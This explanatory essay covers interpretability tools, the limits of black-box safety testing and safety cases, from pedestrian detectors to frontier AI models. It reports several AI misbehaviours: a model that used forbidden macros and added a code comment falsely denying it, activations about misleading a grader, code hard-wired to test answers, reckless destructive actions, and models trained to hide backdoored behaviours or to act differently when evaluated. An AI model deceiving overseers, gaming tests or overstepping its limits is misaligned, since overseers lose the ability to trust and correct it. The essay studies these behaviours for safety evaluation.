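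An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature in a model influenced later features and the final answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to study an odd error by Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active before the tool ran and outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. The model had evidently worked out the answer before using the tool.

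The same researchers at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces sentences instead of scores. It consists of two further copies of the model. One turns a vector into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't require the text to be true. The rebuilt vectors capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

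### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first number in a vector is above 1. Harmful requests produce the vector (3, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). A probe with weights (0, 4) and a constant of −4 gives harmful requests a 98% probability of being harmful and harmless ones 2%. The probe is accurate, but it uses only the second number, which has no effect on whether the model refuses.

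In ablation, the investigator removes part of a vector and lets the model continue, which shows whether that part affects the model's response or only the probe's output. If the second number in the vector for a harmful request is set to zero, the probe's output drops to 2%, but the model still refuses. If the first number is set to zero instead, the probe's output stays at 98%, but the model complies. Steering adds to the vector instead of removing part of it. Adding (3, 0) to the vector for a harmless request makes the model refuse, while adding (0, 2) changes only the probe's output.

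*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a test on two models, each with three planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers found features that were more active when the models pursued these objectives. Suppressing those features lowered the rate at which the objectives appeared from 100% to 0%, while the rate on comparable control prompts stayed at 0%. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so the timing of an intervention matters.

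Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 by editing the text their autoencoder produced from one of the model's internal vectors. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. In another test, they tried to change the rhyme a model was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time.

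Causal tests can mislead too. A large intervention may produce vectors that never occur in normal use, and the model may fail for unrelated reasons. If an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the information, because another part of the network may carry a copy.

### What black-box tests can miss

The main argument for internal evidence is that two models can give the same answers in every test and still behave differently elsewhere. Their computations must differ somewhere, so an investigator who examines those computations might find the difference before it causes harm.

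Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how little black-box tests can reveal in such a case. The theorem concerns a model with a hidden trigger that is either on or off. It is on for at most a share ε of test inputs but for at least a share δ of inputs in real use. When it is off, the outputs are exactly those of a safe model. The evaluator tests *m* random inputs and estimates the average harm in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

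(δ*L* ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

*L* is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger on and off. The model does not have to be deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly in dry weather but a customer drives only in snow.

Suppose the trigger is on for 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 10% of real ones, and always causes harm of 1. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing it, which would leave the evaluator unable to tell a risk of zero from a risk of 10%. A guess of 5% would be wrong by five percentage points either way. The theorem uses a conservative constant, so the minimum error it guarantees is lower, at 2.3 points. By the rule of three, about 30,000 inputs would give a 95% chance of including the trigger.

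Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each question based on earlier answers. In the worst case this doesn't help them find the trigger, but the trigger in that proof is as rare in use as in testing, so with the same numbers the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 percentage points. For a trigger that is always on in use but practically impossible to find in testing, Srivastava relies on cryptography. Whoever controls the model's deployment holds a secret key that activates the trigger, and an evaluator without the key can't find the trigger with any realistic amount of computing.

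For white-box evaluators, Srivastava gives a more favourable result. It assumes a probe that detects whether the trigger is on. If the probe is right for a share α₁ of inputs with the trigger and α₀ of inputs without it, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, an evaluator is said to need

*m* ≥ 18 ÷ (γ²*r*²) × ln(12 ÷ η)

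inputs from testing and as many from real use. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, an error limit of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 of each. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in testing.

The comparison overstates the white-box evaluator's advantage over black-box testing. The theorem assumes that a probe is already available, but training one usually requires labelled examples with the trigger on, which the evaluator lacks. The white-box evaluator also gets inputs from real use, while the black-box evaluator doesn't. With about 740 such inputs, a black-box evaluator could achieve the same precision and confidence by running the model and grading its answers.

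The derivation also contains an error in a formula meant to recover the average harm on inputs with the trigger on. With the 90% probe, a trigger on 10% of inputs, and harm of 1 when the trigger is on and 0 when it is off, the formula gives 0.56 instead of 1. The derivation therefore doesn't establish the sample size, though the limits on black-box testing don't rely on that number.

A related result concerns alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and rules are the intended ones. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) assumes that evaluators see a finite set of interactions and that a model can respond to clues that it is being tested. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour can distinguish two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, so the important question is whether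 such models occur. Santos-Grueiro built one by fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the context only implied one.

Santos-Grueiro also sets an upper limit on this difference. If *I* is the information that the clues give about whether the model is in a test, the probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*). Clues with 3% of the information needed to identify every test with certainty (*I* = 0.02) allow a difference of up to 20 percentage points. More realistic tests can therefore reduce the difference without access to the layers. Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence might also help, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial habit.

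### Audits with a known answer

The theorems leave open whether today's tools help in practice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI agents as investigators.

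Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new audit of the model from Marks and colleagues' study. The model had dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, that all came from a single hidden motive. Agents using the autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had caused it, compared with less than 3% for agents without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools.

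The improvement is large, but these agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If an assessor thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden motive, and an audit that would find one 15% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls only from 50% to 46%.

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was correct.

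| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool dictates | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's outputs, though ordinary users of a commercial chatbot may not be able to use any of them. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

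The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training not to confess. Against models with stronger training not to confess, agents with white-box tools did between three and four percentage points worse than agents without them. Logit lenses and sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

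Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model hid its failure to solve programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers in the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, autoencoder features about AI governance helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With each of two of the black-box tools, the agent discovered the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

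A white-box tool can also seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* with 720 small models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a false rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

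When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Logit lenses, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, gradients tracked which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt and what their values were, which does not establish that the model used them.

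Some of these failures may be due to the test models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour can damage its general abilities. When 80 of the Pando models were retrained with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. Among 19 models from another collection, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). An investigator who wants to know how well a tool will work on a commercial model should therefore test it on a model that is still good at ordinary tasks.

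*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports more demanding tests of natural language autoencoders, using the open model Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language, either from the essay or from the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations while reading it. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. The activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

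Bazzani and Mossing then let the autoencoder read several layers and earlier tokens, and rewarded true statements near the end of training. Most results improved, but the autoencoder got no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. They cite another study in which several tools that read activations were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would alter behaviour. They suspect that activations contain little information about such alternatives. If so, investigators have to change something and run the model again to find out what caused an answer.

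An investigator who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can also compare its activations with those of the fine-tuned model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing the difference revealed the secret word in most models trained to conceal one. On the harder task of detecting broad misalignment after fine-tuning, the method did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

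### Internal findings in system cards

Anthropic uses these tools on its own models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. The finding is convincing because the internal evidence led to a prediction that the researchers could check independently.

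Other findings concern concealment. Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar result for Claude Opus 4.8, whose activations seemed to refer to a grader when neither the prompt nor the answer did. The autoencoder has also detected unstated awareness of being evaluated, for instance in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding.

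In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, much as the replay of the UK AISI incident did. But behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, and the internal evidence helped to interpret them.

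Internal examination did not settle Anthropic's overall judgement either. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. Anthropic was already examining its models' activations when the incidents happened.

### When an interpretation counts as a test

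A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. If most of the harmful requests in its training data contain the word "bomb", it may learn to detect that word. It would then miss a request for a poison and flag a question about bath bombs. Testing it on harmful requests without the word, and harmless ones with it, would expose the problem. Investigators can also train the probe on meaningless labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

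Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that these autoencoders produce plausible features even on language models with random weights. An investigator can therefore use the randomisation test for heat maps here too, by running the same autoencoder method on a randomised copy of the model and seeing which findings disappear.

Texts from natural language autoencoders are the easiest to believe because they read like explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these texts often contain false details about the prompt. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and statements that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another common objection, that an autoencoder may reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it without using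 anything else in the activation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual claims by reversing them and checking whether the rebuilt vector changed accordingly. Only about 2% of the prominent specific claims passed. A good overall reconstruction therefore doesn't show that each sentence in the text is true, and a statement that a model "is trying to avoid detection" is still a hypothesis to test.

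Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation can count as evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, though they accept that many current methods are too unreliable. A claim is falsifiable if it is clear what result would prove it wrong. For example, "this feature represents deception" is hard to refute, but "suppressing this feature will stop the model from hiding failed tests without affecting its other answers" can be tested. Lee and colleagues point out that many interventions fail such tests because they change several behaviours at once or work on some inputs but not on similar ones.

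Reproducibility means that a finding holds in new circumstances. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. A unit that makes the translation masculine could be responding to "doctor" or to "man", and only the first would indicate a bias. Researchers can't tell which it is from the training data, so they need to test the unit on sentences about female doctors and male nurses. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which a feature for refusing requests, found using chat-formatted data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

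A predictive claim identifies failures before anyone has seen them. For example, an investigator might conclude from examining a model's layers that the model will ignore a tool's result whenever it has already calculated a different answer, then write new tasks to test this conclusion. Investigators can also use this standard to compare internal and external methods fairly, by giving both the same budget and counting the new failures each predicts correctly.

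Few published findings meet all three standards. Suppressing the planted objectives was a falsifiable test with controls, but the researchers had chosen the objectives themselves. Discovering the faulty translations confirmed a prediction about training data, but only in one model. In their November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that sparse autoencoders have worked on models with billions of parameters since mid-2024. They still consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they recommend using internal and behavioural evidence together.

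## Combining the evidence in a safety case

To use internal and behavioural evidence together, evaluators need a way to decide what each result is evidence for. Safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent, work out what each part of the system must do to prevent it, and only then look for evidence about the network.

### From hazards to requirements

Engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for hazards in a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera image. They apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "more" to each function of the system. "No detection" means the car doesn't brake for someone on the road. "Late detection" means it brakes but can't stop in time. "More detections than pedestrians" means it may brake sharply for a shadow, and the lorry behind may hit it.

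The engineers then decide how often each accident may happen and divide that allowance among the parts. Fault-tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose at most 1 in 100,000 encounters may end in a collision, where an encounter is any situation in which the car has to brake for a pedestrian. The brakes fail in 1 in a million encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in 1 in 2,000, and a driver who is watching the road fails to react in 1%. A collision happens if the brakes fail, or if the detector and the driver both fail:

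0.000001 + 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000006

That is 0.6 collisions per 100,000 encounters, which is within the limit. In a driverless car, the same detector would cause about 50 per 100,000, or fifty times the limit. In a program that counts pedestrians for city planners, an error rate a hundred times as high would injure no one.

Reversing the calculation gives the highest miss rate the detector is allowed. With an attentive driver, it can miss at most (0.00001 − 0.000001) ÷ 0.01 = 0.0009 of pedestrians, or about 1 in 1,100. Without a driver, it can miss only about 1 in 110,000. These limits are per encounter, while developers usually measure accuracy per image. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may find the same person in the next, but it may also miss someone in dark clothing in every frame.

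Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the detector and the driver fail independently. Suppose 5% of encounters happen at night and the detector makes all its mistakes then, missing 1% of pedestrians at night. The driver fails to react in 10% of encounters at night and 0.5% by day, which is still about 1% overall. Both fail in 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 of encounters, so the collision rate is about five times the limit.

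Darkness can make a second sensor or network fail in the same way as the first. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) calls it an open challenge to divide a reliability target between two channels that may fail together. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviews 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and finds none that focused on defending against failures with a common cause.

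The original limit of 1 in 100,000 also needs a basis. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest borrowing principles from existing regulation, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as human performance or a system without AI. They combine this with HAZOP and fault trees, and say that nobody should expect a definitive method while the technology is changing so fast.

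### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires manufacturers to produce a safety case. According to Zhang and Li's summary of the standard, manufacturers must argue that the safety requirements are complete and use evidence from development to show that the product meets them. Completeness is easy to overlook, but a detector may meet every listed requirement and still be dangerous if none of them covers people in wheelchairs.

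A safety case consists of claims, arguments that break each claim down into smaller ones, and evidence for the smallest claims. For the car with an attentive driver, the top claim might be that at most 1 in 100,000 encounters ends in a collision on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The argument is that this follows from five smaller claims:

1. The hazard analysis covers the ways in which the detector could contribute to a collision.
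2. The detector misses the pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,100 encounters.
3. The driver fails to react in at most 1% of the encounters that the detector misses.
4. The brakes fail in at most 1 in a million encounters.
5. The streets, weather, camera and software in use match those in the tests.

The third claim concerns only the encounters that the detector misses, because the driver's average performance is not enough to judge how the driver performs in those. In the night-driving example, the driver fails in 10% of them, so the claim is false.

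Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, which Zhao and colleagues use, claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions". Separate symbols show the context and the assumptions, such as the speed limit and the attentive driver. An assessor can follow a test result upwards to see which claims depend on it.

### What each result can support

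The table shows four invented results for the detector.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate test | No misses in 3,400 independent encounters | Claim 2, with 95% confidence | Encounters unlike those in the test |
| Attack | A printed pattern on a jacket makes the detector miss the wearer | The existence of a hazard | How often people will wear such a pattern |
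| Proof | No brightness change of up to 1% hides the pedestrian in 190 of 200 images | Stable detection in those 190 scenes | Other scenes and larger changes |
| Layer picture | Heat maps highlight zebra crossings as well as people | A suspicion that the detector relies on crossings | Whether it does |

Only the first result directly supports a number in the safety case. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need about 330,000 encounters without a miss. The attack contributes to the first claim by adding a hazard to the list. Engineers must then decide whether the pattern could occur by accident, whether anyone would use it deliberately, and whether radar would still detect the wearer. A failed attack would have been weak evidence that no such pattern exists, unless the same attack was known to work on vulnerable detectors.

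Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. Searching for as many adversarial examples as possible helps developers repair a detector, but the number found does not measure how often the detector will fail in traffic. If the developers retrain the network on those examples, the 3,400 encounters no longer count in full as evidence, because the network has changed.

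The proof rules out one cause of failure, small brightness changes, in 190 scenes. It would support the second claim more strongly if the engineers could show that such changes cause many misses in practice, or that the 190 scenes represent most encounters. The heat maps suggest that the detector relies on crossings, but the engineers need an experiment to confirm this. They could edit the crossings out of the images, or film people who step into the road elsewhere, and measure how many people the detector misses. The safety case can then include that miss rate and the share of encounters that happen away from crossings.

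### Templates and standards

The argument in a safety case can follow an existing template. In the one by Zhao and colleagues, the top goal is that the network is sufficiently safe, and the strategy is to show that it has every property that matters for safety. They develop only reliability in detail. Interpretability and robustness share a goal that the main diagram leaves undeveloped.

The reliability claim concerns the probability of failure on a random demand, such as one encounter, weighted by the operational profile. Evidence from development supplies the initial confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. To connect development work with the failure rate, the template divides the network's error into three parts:

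total error = ambiguity in the task + limits of the network's design + imperfect training

Suppose some images are so unclear that even the best possible classifier would get 0.2% of cases wrong. The best network of the chosen design gets 0.3% wrong, and the trained network 0.6%. The trained network's error then consists of 0.2% from the unclear images, 0.1% from the design and 0.3% from training. Better training could remove at most the last part, so a requirement of 0.1% would call for a better camera or a second sensor. In practice nobody can measure the three parts exactly, and the step from "we verified robustness on these images" to "we are 90% confident in this failure rate" still depends on judgement. Zhao and colleagues describe their mapping from development work to the error as an initial idea.

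The 2021 follow-up by Dong and colleagues adds to the argument by refining the method, which weights failure rates in small regions of inputs by the operational profile. Their templates make the reliability claim depend on how rigorously the developers carried out the method's four steps. An assessor who accepts the final number therefore has to accept each step, including the estimated profile. Dong and colleagues tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application.

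AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a process for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers produce part of the safety argument and the evidence for it at each stage. For example, if they conclude from the hazard analysis that a detector must recognise people in wheelchairs, they have to show in the data stage that the training and test sets contain enough of them, and report results for them separately in the verification stage. These checks make a dangerous weakness easier to notice when the model's average performance is good.

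International standards are slowly starting to cover neural networks. Zhang and Li noted in 2019 that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, did not recommend AI, so it offered no way to verify a neural network. ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of assessment methods, and its second part, from 2023, covers the use of formal methods. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025. An assessor can use the series to choose and describe a robustness test, but the acceptable failure rate has to come from the hazard analysis.

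ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the second of which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation, such as a detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchairs. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO has to renew, replace or withdraw after a few years.

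### Two views of layer pictures

Safety specialists disagree about whether visualisations of a neural network's layers belong in a safety case. Zhang and Li judged that they do not contribute meaningfully to safety assurance. Markus Borg argued almost the opposite in "Explainability First!", his contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (eds. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). He held that outside assessors need explainability before they can accept an argument that a neural network is safe.

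The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang and Li also call better interpretability "a crucial need" in safety-critical applications. They compare the research with properties that IEC 61508 requires, such as correctness, completeness, repeatability and fault tolerance. By these criteria, evidence is a result that another team can reproduce and compare with a requirement, which rules out a heat map with no pass mark. For someone who shares Borg's concern, evidence also includes anything that lets an independent assessor follow and challenge the developer's reasoning. An assessor who receives only a failure rate cannot tell whether the detector recognises people or crossings.

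A definition in Greenyer and colleagues' report can be used to test whether a picture meets this need. A working group at the seminar proposed that a representation counts as an explanation of something for a particular group of people only if it makes a representative member of that group understand it. For example, a navigation system's log of traffic messages may explain a strange detour to an engineer but not to a driver. By this definition, a picture explains a network to assessors only if seeing it makes them understand the network better, which researchers can measure. In the experiment with 200 participants and a faulty dog-breed classifier, heat maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

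Borg's demand is reasonable, but the layer visualisations available so far seldom meet it. A developer who includes one in a safety case should therefore state the suspicion it raised, describe the experiment that followed and link its result to the claim.

### A frontier model

AI companies now write arguments of this kind about their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers three types of catastrophe: misaligned models acting against the interests of the organisation they work in, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

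The chapter on misalignment is the most like an engineer's safety case. Its hazard analysis lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research, and eight main claims support the conclusion that the risk is low:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
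3. Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It is somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unknown, general misalignment.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
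8. The risk from misalignment that someone has engineered deliberately is low.

The seventh claim corresponds to the first claim about the pedestrian detector, and nobody can prove that either list of hazards is complete. The other claims use words such as "unlikely" where the car's safety case has numbers, because there is no record of comparable catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of the training process, and tests of the finished models. These lines are not independent, because if a model could hide its misalignment, its test results would look good and the record of earlier models might too. Much of the argument therefore depends on the first claim.

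A clean test result is much weaker evidence against misalignment if a misaligned model could hide the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor initially gives severe, general misalignment a probability of 10%. If a misaligned model could not hide it, the tests would detect it 95% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 0.6%. If the model could hide it well enough to reduce the detection rate to 10%, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 9%. An assessor who is 90% sure that the model could not hide it would end up at about 1.5%, and two thirds of that remaining probability would come from the 10% chance that it could.

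Anthropic acknowledges this dependence as a limitation. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. The evidence for the second claim was also incomplete, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during the UK AISI test.

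### METR's review

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of this chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

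That last doubt is the most serious for a safety case. If Anthropic would probably have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this one is safe. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, where it questioned how sensitive the alignment tests were, given the model's evaluation awareness.

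Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve, so someone has to notice when it no longer applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that this is difficult. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

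Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic obstacle to outside review is that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but "somewhat likely" has no agreed meaning, so two reviewers could accept the same claim and still disagree about the risk.

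### Claims that regulators want verified

Regulators are starting to ask for evidence on the same questions. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these instruments increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not start to escape human control and has only limited capacity to cause catastrophe. Like Santos-Grueiro, they point out that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model without hidden objectives from one that conceals them throughout testing.

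Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. One of their examples is the use of layer visualisation to comply with the EU AI Act. The Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly but sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be, so a company could formally comply with a heat map that explains very little. Their survey is a rough guide to the law, since they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text.

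Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which developers add three kinds of internal evidence to the usual tests. A probe would show that the model represents a property, an intervention on its activations would show which components produce the behaviour, and a comparison with an earlier version would show that safety training created the mechanism. An independent verifier would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment, apply thresholds fixed in advance and publish the outcome whether or not the model meets them. Seth and Sankarapu consider this partly feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet fully feasible for the largest models.

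They consider the strongest objection to this proposal to be that the internal evidence could be just as fragile, since the model may not use what a probe reads. They answer that three different methods are unlikely to mislead in the same way, and that regulators should ask for narrower claims if the trial fails. The trial also seems poorly suited to the problem they start from. It accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making bioweapons", which excludes claims like "the model has no hidden objective".

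The best reply to their main argument is that a safety case may not need to show that a model has no hidden objectives. AI control researchers design safeguards meant to keep harm within limits even if the model is misaligned. Similarly, the pedestrian detector's safety case allows the detector to miss 1 person in 1,100 because a driver is watching. Seth and Sankarapu respond that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself.

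The reply is persuasive for an assessor who wants to know whether a particular use is safe enough, as long as someone tests the safeguards against models at least as capable as the one in use. It does not help a company that must certify that its model has no hidden objectives. Current methods can't support that certification, so a regulator would do better to require evidence about the safeguards and the harm they can contain.
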